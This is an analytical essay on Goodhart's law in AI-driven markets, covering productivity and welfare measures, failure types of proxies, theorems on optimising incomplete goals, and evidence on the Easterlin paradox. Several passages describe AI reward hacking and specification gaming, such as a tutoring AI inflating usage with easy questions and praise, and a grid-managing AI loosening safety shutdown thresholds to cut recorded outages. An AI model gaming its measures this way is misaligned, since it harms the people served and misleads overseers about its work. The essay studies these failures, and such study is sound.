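# Goodhart's Law in Markets with Superhuman AI: Do Productivity Gains Track Human Wellbeing?

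## Productivity, wellbeing and the measures that stand between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. It began as a remark about British monetary policy, and people now apply it to school tests, hospital waiting times and the training of artificial intelligence. It also applies to markets, where firms pursue profit and governments pursue growth in output. Both are proxies, measurable quantities pursued in place of what people broadly want from an economy, which is for their lives to go well. Profit and output have been decent proxies for a long time. Material living standards in the advanced countries have risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution (Korinek, 2019, *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). It is contested whether profit and output will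 remain decent proxies once highly capable AI does much of the selling, producing and deciding, and the answer depends on what each measure contains.

### What the economic measures record

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) by an index of the hours of all workers, including the self-employed and relatives who work unpaid in a family business. Labour productivity in American business outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to revised figures in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

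Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs together, and economists estimate its growth as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour share × growth in hours)

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. Suppose output grows by 4 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, with a labour share of 60 per cent. Labour productivity then grows by about 3 per cent, but total factor productivity, which is output per unit of capital and labour combined, grows by only 4 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 2.2 per cent. The 0.8-point difference comes from the increase in capital per hour worked. A country that invests heavily in AI chips can therefore report fast growth in output per hour while its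 total factor productivity grows much more slowly.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total output of an economy. Martin's *GDP and Welfare* notes that statisticians can calculate it by adding up incomes, spending or the value that each producer adds. Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would pay for a good minus what they do pay. If a parent would pay up to £40 for an hour of tutoring and the tutor charges £25, the surplus is £15, which no accounts record. If a free app of equal quality replaces the tutor, the parent's surplus rises to £40 and £25 of spending disappears from GDP. NIESR, a British economic research institute, lists such free digital goods among the things whose effect on welfare is hard to measure, though it considers GDP a reasonable measure of marketable output.

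Economists have known since the first national accounts that GDP is a poor measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, who pioneered the accounts, told the US Congress in 1934 that one can "scarcely" infer a nation's welfare from its national income, a warning that IPSP (2026) repeats. GDP leaves out much that matters to welfare. *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, by David Goodhart and Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's Law is named, gives the example of someone who leaves a full-time job to look after an elderly parent. GDP falls because the country loses both a worker's output and a care home's fees, yet in most cases the parent is much happier at home. Counting unpaid work in the home would have made British GDP 63 per cent higher in 2016. GDP also counts activity that does not add to welfare, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Beyond GDP* points to its inclusion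 of trade in illicit drugs. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 international accounting standard, acknowledges that governments have widely used GDP to stand for people's wellbeing despite statisticians' routine advice against it.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and there is no agreement on what that consists of. Most of economics uses a preference-satisfaction account, in which a person is better off when they get more of what they want. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. They call this kind of wellbeing utility, but the word is easily used for other kinds too. Martin, for example, defines it as happiness or satisfaction, although a person can get what they wanted and not enjoy it.

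A rival account bases wellbeing on experience, either how people feel from hour to hour or how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Economists who study wellbeing now lean towards asking people to rate their satisfaction on a fixed scale, according to Skeptic's *The Measure of the Wealth of Nations*. One common version is the Cantril ladder, on which respondents place their own life between the worst and best possible. Amartya Sen's capability approach instead bases wellbeing on what people are able to do and be, so good health and an education count even for someone who makes little use of them.

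These accounts often agree, but not always. For example, a hungry person who gets a meal does better on all of them. A student whose AI assistant writes all her essays does well by her own preferences and reported satisfaction, while her ability to construct an argument declines. Someone who has adapted to a disability or to poverty may report a contented life despite having very few options. The origin of a preference matters too. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that satisfying a preference that someone else has induced is not equivalent to satisfying one that a person formed for themselves. If that is right, a firm can create wants and meet them while leaving people no better off, and no one could tell this from their choices alone.

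### Where Goodhart's law came from

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold, could be predicted from national income and interest rates. His 1970 results suggested that it could, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. If so, the authorities could control the amount of money through interest rates alone, and had little need for the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force almost continuously since 1939. The Bank used this work as one argument for lifting the limits, which ended in 1971.

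Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, and inflation did surge afterwards. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks that were free to compete bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. M1 remained predictable. Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he turned this into the claim, which he calls a "jocular footnote", that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control.

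The Thatcher government then provided a cleaner example when it made a target for £M3, a measure of the money supply, the centrepiece of its economic strategy, although the Bank of England had warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was unreliable. £M3 jumped by nearly 5 per cent in a single month in 1980, after a control on deposits was removed, and continued to grow fast, but incomes did not surge with it.

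The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), the American social scientist Donald Campbell noted the problem independently of Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will tamper with it and the more it will distort the activity behind it. For example, police under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes can leave complaints off the books until they have solved them. In Goodhart's example, banks competed for business in the ordinary way, without cheating, and a correlation that had held under the old rules still broke down under the new ones. Both patterns matter for markets, since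 higher sales can stop meaning happier customers whether or not a firm is dishonest.

### What a competitive market guarantees

The first welfare theorem is a precise version of the claim that self-interested trade serves people. According to the theorem, a competitive market outcome is Pareto efficient under certain conditions, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier lists the conditions. A market must exist for everything that matters to people, including the relevant qualities of each good. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, with none large enough to influence them. People must have well-defined preferences, and there must always be some small change they would like. There must be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are not reflected in its price.

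To prove this, suppose a different arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the money left over to make themselves better off. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total than everything the economy now produces. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so they cannot supply it.

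The argument assumes that preferences come from outside the market and that the person who chooses is the person who benefits. Perrier argues that AI undermines both assumptions. When an AI assistant shops for someone, the chooser is no longer the beneficiary, and when a system shapes what people want, their preferences come partly from the market. Perrier shows that the theorem can still hold if institutions price these effects, govern them or hold them fixed, but this is a demanding condition. Korinek identifies a further limitation, which is that the theorem concerns the use of existing resources, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the market to steer invention towards what society most needs.

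Even when every condition holds, an efficient market need not distribute wealth evenly. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would leave the owner with less. Demand also depends on how much people can pay. If a wealthy family would pay £60 an hour for a tutor to polish an essay and a poor family can pay only £20 for help with reading, the tutor goes to the wealthy family, even if the poor child would gain far more. Market prices weight every dollar equally, but Korinek observes that most people would attach more ethical value to a dollar lost by a minimum-wage worker than to a dollar gained by a billionaire.

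Korinek argues that the common proposal to have markets maximise output and governments then redistribute it works cleanly only with taxes and transfers that leave everyone's behaviour unchanged, and no such taxes exist. Prices still reflect scarcity and much of what people value. For example, Korinek writes that the market will provide eggs from humanely kept hens if enough shoppers want them. But the market can respond to such preferences only when they concern things shoppers know about.

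### From wellbeing to the productivity figures

Between a person's wellbeing and the national productivity figures lies a chain of proxies, in which each quantity stands in for the one before it:

wellbeing → choice → profit → the goal given to an AI → measured productivity

An AI tutoring app for twelve-year-olds could improve a child's wellbeing by teaching fractions, building some confidence and perhaps freeing up an evening. But a parent chooses the app after seeing a demonstration and some star ratings, and cannot easily tell what the child will know by next summer. The child decides each day whether to open the app, and may prefer a version with more cartoons to one that teaches more.

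Profit is a proxy for choice because satisfied families renew, but families that forget to cancel renew too. Some of the good the app does also never reaches the firm as revenue, such as the parents' consumer surplus or the benefit to a whole class when one pupil stops delaying the lesson. Profit is also too slow and noisy to guide a tutor from one exercise to the next, so the firm gives its AI a target it can measure every day, such as minutes of use. The AI can raise that number by teaching well, but also by asking easy questions and praising generously. Perrier writes the gap between an AI's objective, U, and the welfare of the person it acts for, W, as D = U − W. In the app, U is minutes of use and W is how well things go for the child.

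Finally, statisticians record the subscriptions, adjust for prices and divide by hours worked. If the tutoring app displaces human tutors, hours fall and measured productivity rises, whether or not students learned fractions. An excellent free version would barely show up in the statistics because there would be no subscriptions to record.

Small losses add up along such a chain. Suppose each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, which would be high for social science, and the errors at each link are independent. The correlation between wellbeing and measured productivity is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41, even before anyone tries to raise any of the measures. But a parent who sees a bad school report can drop the app and warn other parents, which ties profit more closely to learning.

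### Competition, selection and capable AI

Goodhart's law can apply to a market even though no one runs it, because competition can produce much the same result as an instruction to maximise profit. Firms differ in their aims, and some owners care about more than money, but firms that lose money for long enough close, profitable ones attract investment, and rivals copy what works. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this sort of filtering as a form of optimisation. If only the cases that score above some threshold on the proxy are kept, the survivors will look as though someone had chosen them for their scores, and bankruptcy acts as such a threshold for firms. According to Korinek, where a profitable practice is ethically doubtful, the business goes to whoever has the fewest scruples about it. The filter is loose in places, since a firm with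 little competition or a patient owner can forgo profit for years. Where customers can judge quality, the filter also removes firms that serve them badly.

By December 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, which plan and act on their own towards a goal that someone has given them. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Superhuman AI would do most economically useful work better than the best people. It would add optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how capably someone pushes a proxy up. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on this pressure. A human product manager might test six versions of the tutoring app's reminder message in a year, while a superhuman agent could write a new one for each child every evening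 and learn from every reply.

Buyers could have such agents too. A parent's AI might test twenty tutoring apps on the mistakes the child makes, and cancel a subscription the parent forgot. Recent economic work that Perrier cites suggests that AI intermediaries can make it cheaper to learn what people want and to enforce contracts, but that this doesn't guarantee people end up better off.

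## What happens to an imperfect measure when it is optimised harder

Optimising harder does not harm every proxy. The effect depends on whether the proxy differs from what people want because of chance, because of what it leaves out or because someone has tampered with it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four types of failure

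Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Choosing the option with the highest score selects partly for real value and partly for error that raised the score. Suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to everyone, and each person bids an honest estimate that is as often too high as too low. The winner is probably someone who overestimated, as Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains. A company that buys start-ups at auction will tend to overpay for the same reason, even if its valuations are right on average, unless it lowers its bids to compensate.

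In extremal failure, a measure that tracks its goal in the ordinary range stops tracking it far outside that range. Among children who use a tutoring app for 10 to 40 minutes a day, those who use it longer may well learn more. But if a firm gets them to use it for four hours a day, no one has observed whether that pattern still holds, and the extra time may come out of sleep.

Causal failure occurs when pursuing the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. An energy company can use measured wind speeds to decide where to build a wind farm, but a large enough farm alters the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when the company understood everything correctly beforehand.

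Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In Arbital's example, a rule requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3 per cent. Accountants then arrange balance sheets to show the highest reserves the law allows, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound.

Real cases often mix these types. Parents who choose an app by its star rating will be somewhat disappointed because of noise in the ratings alone. Once app makers know how parents choose, they can also profit by buying reviews.

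### How much of an apparent gain is real

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let a product's score be its value to the buyer plus an error. Both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the error is independent of the value, and all quantities are measured from their averages. Write σ²v for the variance of value and σ²e for the variance of the error. The best estimate of value is the score m, multiplied by the covariance of value and score and divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is independent, the covariance is just σ²v, and the variance of the score is σ²v + σ²e. So:

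expected value given m = m × σ²v / (σ²v + σ²e)

If the error in the score has the same variance as the value it measures, half of the apparent gain is real, so an app that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the app is on average only 2 points better.

Harder optimisation widens the gap between score and value here, but it also improves the product. Suppose value and error each have a standard deviation of 1. A manager who keeps the highest-scoring of six versions of a reminder message can expect a score of about 1.8 and a value of 0.9. An AI agent that keeps the highest-scoring of a million independent versions can expect a score of about 6.9 and a value of 3.4. The overestimate grows from 0.9 to 3.4, but users are much better served.

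This reassuring result depends on the noise being similar for every option. Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the chooser can estimate their value to within a couple of dollars. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. Buyers who go by estimated quality alone will therefore tend to choose the products they are least able to judge.

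The multiplier also depends on whether value and error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows them to have a covariance c, which changes the multiplier to (σ²v + c) / (σ²v + σ²e + 2c). A negative c could describe firms that cut spending on the product to fund advertising. If value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less value. The paper's own result covers only cases in which value varies more than error, where the multiplier is always positive.

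### When rare errors are very large

When errors are normally distributed, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score still indicates high value. Suppose instead that one app in a thousand has fake reviews that add 10 points to its score, while all other scores are exactly right. True quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and apps with fake reviews are as good on average as the rest. If a parent considers only apps that score above 2, their average quality is 2.3, and 4 per cent of them have fake reviews. If the parent raises the bar to 4, the share with fake reviews rises to 97 per cent and average quality falls to 0.13, so being choosier leads to a much worse choice.

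With a bar above 10, quality would rise again, because even the fakers would need some merit to pass. There is no such recovery when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so an even larger error is always a realistic possibility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, raising the bar without limit leaves average value no higher than it was with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, average value instead grows without limit.

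Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the bar rises.

| Outcome | What happens under ever harder selection | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The proxy's correlation with the goal fades among top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal value, normal error with a smaller variance |
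| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed value, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where value is lowest |

In the benign case, an economist who looked only at the most profitable firms might find almost no relation between profit and benefit to customers, even though these firms served customers far better than the average firm.

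In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the worst products have the largest errors, as might happen if firms with little to offer put the most effort into persuasion. Average value then falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the bar and b describes how quickly the error's tail thins out. With b = 3, doubling the bar cuts average value to a quarter. Value falls faster when b is larger, even though the tail is then thinner, because the effect of raising the bar depends on which products have the large errors as well as on how large the errors get.

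It is hard to know which of these cases a given market resembles. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that developers use to score AI outputs and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they warn that errors are probably not independent of value in practice, and that heavy tails are common elsewhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong case is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for the better outcomes are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that the strong case is common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in AI training, a proxy often tracks quality early on but stops tracking it under strong optimisation. A firm that had seen only the early stage would have no warning of the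 change.

### Goals that leave things out

Profit measures some things wrongly and omits others entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the omissions by describing the world with L attributes that people care about and giving an AI a goal that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. People are better off with more of any attribute, and the AI scores higher on its goal with more of any attribute the goal includes. Each attribute uses up some limited resource and has a lowest possible level.

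Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the measure includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising. This would happen even if the AI had no hostility to the omitted attributes, because they take up resources it could use elsewhere.

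Optimising a measure that leaves out some of what people value can help them at first and then leave them worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose overall utility is the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. An AI that pursues only revenue and engagement raises utility at first, because those two scores start low. Utility peaks at 20, when every score is 5. The AI keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two scores are zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1, less than at the start.

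Their second theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes.

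In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because a lower limit on the omitted attributes can prevent the harm. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is an improvement for a society that started with 2 of each but a loss for one that started with 3 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is one.

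Neth proposes a simpler test, called Actual Balance. It holds if the measure omits some attribute that is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the test holds, optimising the measure to completion leaves people worse off than they are now. Neth applies the argument to policies that aim only at raising GDP. The test is easier to apply to an economy than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, since one can ask whether profit ignores anything, such as time with one's children, that no amount of other goods could make up for if people lost it completely.

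Both arguments concern the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they imply nothing about how fast the harm arrives. They also assume that maintaining an attribute the measure omits always uses resources the optimiser could spend elsewhere, which is often false in a firm. Rested staff make fewer mistakes and satisfied customers recommend the product, so even a firm that pursues only profit has reason to look after both, up to a point.

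### Why weak incentives can be best

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort between several tasks and is paid a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. One of their examples is a teacher. Tests can measure pupils' basic skills, but not whether they have become more curious or better at making an argument. A bonus for test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it will also shift attention towards what the tests cover.

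Suppose employers can measure only the first of two tasks. In the simplest case, with accurate measurement or a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The two C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 3 an hour. The net gain is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so even a small bonus does harm. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and the best bonus is higher than it would be for test practice alone.

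In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder finds an hour spent on punctuality as tiring as an hour spent on care, and is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder spends no time on care, because an hour spent on punctuality now pays better. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer one to the other and is willing to do as the homeowner asks, so the best contract has no bonus. This holds only if the builder is willing to work without extra pay, because a builder who did nothing without it would also do nothing for a fixed fee.

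Firms seem to behave this way. Home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, where quality is easier to specify and check, often do. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that franchisees at fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to run it down for quick sales. These patterns fit the model but don't prove it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that remodelling contracts may also lack rewards for timely completion because homeowners often change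 the design partway through.

Competition can make it hard for firms to keep incentives weak. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models firms that compete for talented staff by offering ever larger performance bonuses, which shift effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. According to an earlier version (Bénabou and Tirole, 2013), some competition raises welfare, because an employer with too much power over its workers makes incentives too weak, but beyond a certain point more competition lowers welfare. Competition could also make it hard for a firm to keep its AI's sales target deliberately modest when its rivals don't do the same.

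### When growth makes up for neglect

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold resources fixed, but highly capable AI might increase them enormously. Suppose an economy divides a budget B between measured goods, m, and unmeasured goods, u, and wellbeing is √m + √u, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. With B = 1, an even split gives wellbeing of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, while spending everything on measured goods gives 1.00.

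Doubling the budget raises the all-measured result to √2, or 1.41 again. Growth fully makes up for the neglect, though an even split of the larger budget would have given people 2.00. At 2.4 per cent a year, the recent rate of American productivity growth, a budget takes about 29 years to double, and at 10 per cent it takes about seven. Someone who expects AI to bring very fast growth can therefore accept that markets neglect unmeasured goods and still expect people to end up better off.

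Now suppose wellbeing is √(m × u), so that each kind of good is useful only in combination with the other. If u is zero, wellbeing is zero however large the budget B becomes. If 1 per cent of the budget still goes to unmeasured goods, wellbeing is about a fifth of what an even split would give, so the budget would have to grow fivefold to make up the difference.

| Spending | Wellbeing = √m + √u | Wellbeing = √(m × u) |
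|---|---|---|
| B = 1, even split | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| B = 1, all measured | 1.00 | 0 |
| B = 2, all measured | 1.41 | 0 |
| B = 2, even split | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Much of the disagreement about growth is about which formula is more accurate, and that probably varies from one good to another. More comfortable homes may make up for a duller high street, but it is harder to believe they could make up for having no friends.

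Few firms ignore unmeasured goods completely, and even a little concern for them helps a great deal. Under the first formula, suppose that whoever divides the budget gives unmeasured goods half the weight they deserve. Those goods then receive a fifth of the budget, and wellbeing is 1.34, only 5 per cent below the best possible. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI agents and show why the shape of the returns matters. If the first small effort on an unmeasured quality is extremely productive, as it is with square roots, an agent with any concern for that quality will put some effort into it. Otherwise, the agent may neglect it entirely.

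### When a proxy stays safe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stronger optimisation of a proxy does not always reduce performance on the real target, and the same models identify some cases in which it is safe. If the proxy's only flaw is light-tailed noise unrelated to value, stronger optimisation brings more value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a proxy omits attributes that matter, an optimiser can do no harm as long as it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and its goal values the included attributes correctly. A factory that could raise output only in ways that left the river unchanged would meet the first condition for the river, but to protect every omitted attribute this way, someone must first think of them all.

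Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised can also work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal based on outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, because a safe goal would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that, under mild conditions, there is a proxy that does better when moderately optimised than no informed optimisation would, even if designers can convey very little information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their catastrophe result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals, at most, something about other outcomes in the same cluster. People generalise more freely than that, so the result may overstate how much information a safe goal needs.

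An important objection is that the theorems about harm concern a fixed proxy, while people in real markets keep revising theirs. Parents stop trusting star ratings, review sites remove fake reviews, and firms whose customers leave look for better measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support the objection. They consider an optimiser that reduces an attribute omitted from its goal only when this improves an attribute the goal includes. If people regularly update the goal to cover the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, each step improves people's lives, provided the optimiser does not change the world too quickly for them to react.

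Neth replies that this requires too much information. To know which attributes matter most, people would have to measure the things they were using a proxy to avoid measuring. A more modest approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even this can be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has several possible causes. A parent whose child is doing badly at school may blame the app, the teacher or a new group of friends.

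Fixing one failure can also lead to another. Wang and Huang compare repeatedly repairing AI scoring systems to "whack-a-mole", since after each repair the gaming tends to shift to another quality that nobody was monitoring. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI that manages an electricity grid is judged partly on the number of outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. The operator can forbid this once someone notices it, but cannot list every such trick in advance.

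How well revision works depends on how quickly people notice harm compared with how quickly the optimiser adapts. If a school sends home three reports a year, parents have three chances a year to reconsider a tutoring app. An app that adjusts its lessons every evening can make more than a hundred changes between reports. If the parents have their own AI check each week what the child has learned, the app can make only seven changes between checks.

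## How closely economic growth has tracked wellbeing so far

If output is a good proxy for wellbeing, people should become better off as their economy grows. Economists have argued for fifty years over whether they do. In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness surveys, found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole showed no lasting rise in happiness as the country grew richer. This is called the Easterlin paradox. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), its current form is that richer countries are happier on average at any one time, but countries that grow faster over the long run do not gain happiness faster. Happiness here means how people rate their lives as a whole.

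Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare themselves with others. Someone who gets a raise moves ahead of their colleagues, but if everyone gets the same raise, nobody moves ahead. People also get used to what they have and raise their standards. Growth may also do damage that offsets its benefits, such as pollution or weaker ties between neighbours. According to one theory that O'Connor describes, this damage itself adds to growth. A family that no longer feels safe in the free local park might pay for a gym and a bigger garden instead, and that spending would raise GDP.

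### Absolute and relative income

*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) argues that earlier researchers had too little data and measured income on the wrong scale. Early studies compared a handful of countries with similar incomes. By 2008 the Gallup World Poll, which uses the 0-to-10 Cantril ladder, covered more than 130 countries at every level of development. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) reports a correlation above 0.8 between a country's average ladder score and the logarithm of its GDP per head.

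When satisfaction is plotted against income on a logarithmic scale, the line stays straight through the richest countries. Equal percentage changes count equally on this scale, so a rise from $500 to $600 a year has the same effect as a rise from $50,000 to $60,000. Each extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but there is no point at which further growth stops helping. The same relationship flattens out when plotted against plain dollars, which can make it look as if money stops mattering above some threshold. The economist Richard Layard once put that threshold at about $15,000 per head.

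Sacks and colleagues used the same data to test whether comparison explains the paradox. Suppose that:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(own income) + r × ln(own income / average income)

Here b is the effect of absolute income and r is the effect of being ahead of others. Within one country, average income is the same for everyone, so the slope between income and satisfaction is b + r. Between countries, the typical person earns roughly the average, so the last term nearly vanishes and the slope is about b. If only relative income mattered, b would be zero and rich countries would be no happier than poor ones.

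Sacks and colleagues estimate a slope between countries of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations of satisfaction for each unit of log income, and a slope within countries of 0.3 to 0.5. The two are so close that r must be small. However, the within-country estimate involves some judgement, because the raw slopes were only 0.22 to 0.28. Sacks and colleagues scaled them up because much of the variation in a survey respondent's monthly income is temporary.

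Easterlin offered another explanation for why richer countries are happier, which he called the head-start hypothesis. The countries that industrialised first also had strong institutions and were the first to adopt unemployment protection and other welfare policies. If those policies made people happier, rich countries would be happier than poor ones even if GDP itself had no effect. Comparing countries at a single point in time can't separate these explanations, so the dispute depends on whether happiness rises as countries grow richer over time.

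### Growth over time

Easterlin examined nine European countries up to 1989 and found no relation between growth and satisfaction. Sacks and colleagues extended the same series to 2007 and found that satisfaction rose with income in eight of the nine countries and fell in Belgium. After allowing for changes in the survey questions, Stevenson and Wolfers found that Japan, long a standard example of growth without rising happiness, had become happier. In the United States, however, happiness did not rise over about 35 years of growth.

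Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, object that this sort of evidence mixes long-run trends with the business cycle. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series can show happiness and income rising together even if neither has a lasting effect on the other. They fitted a long-run happiness trend for each country and checked whether the trend was steeper in countries with faster growth. They found no significant relation in 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data from the World and European Values Surveys, or in 96 countries with 12 to 15 years of Gallup data.

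These results depend on which countries and periods are included. Easterlin and O'Connor left out former communist countries whose surveys began only after their economies had collapsed, because those series capture a recovery. The relation becomes significant if those countries are included. In the Gallup data, it also becomes significant without them if the minimum length of a series is lowered from 12 years to 10. There are good reasons for both choices, but a finding that changes when the minimum length changes by two years is weak evidence that growth has no effect on wellbeing.

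### What a doubling of income buys

The disagreement looks smaller when every estimate is in the same units. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. It finds that, other things being equal, people whose log income is one unit higher rate their lives 0.4 points higher on average on a 0–10 ladder. Doubling income adds 0.69 log units, so people with twice the income rate their lives about 0.3 points higher (0.4 × 0.69).

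Easterlin and O'Connor express their estimates as the time an extra percentage point of annual growth would take to raise happiness by one point. Their results from the values surveys imply 1,000 years, their Gallup results imply 500, and their largest estimated effect implies 100. These effects are larger than they sound, because an extra percentage point of growth for 100 years adds only about one log unit of income. The largest is therefore about one point per log unit, more than twice what Oparina and colleagues find across individuals.

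| Comparison | Points gained when income doubles |
|---|---|
| Individuals, other things equal (*The Easterlin Paradox at 50*) | 0.3 |
| Countries at one time (Sacks and colleagues), taking a standard deviation as about 2 points | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Long-run trends, values surveys (Easterlin and O'Connor) | 0.07 |
| Long-run trends, Gallup (Easterlin and O'Connor) | 0.14 |
| Largest estimate from Easterlin and O'Connor | 0.7 |

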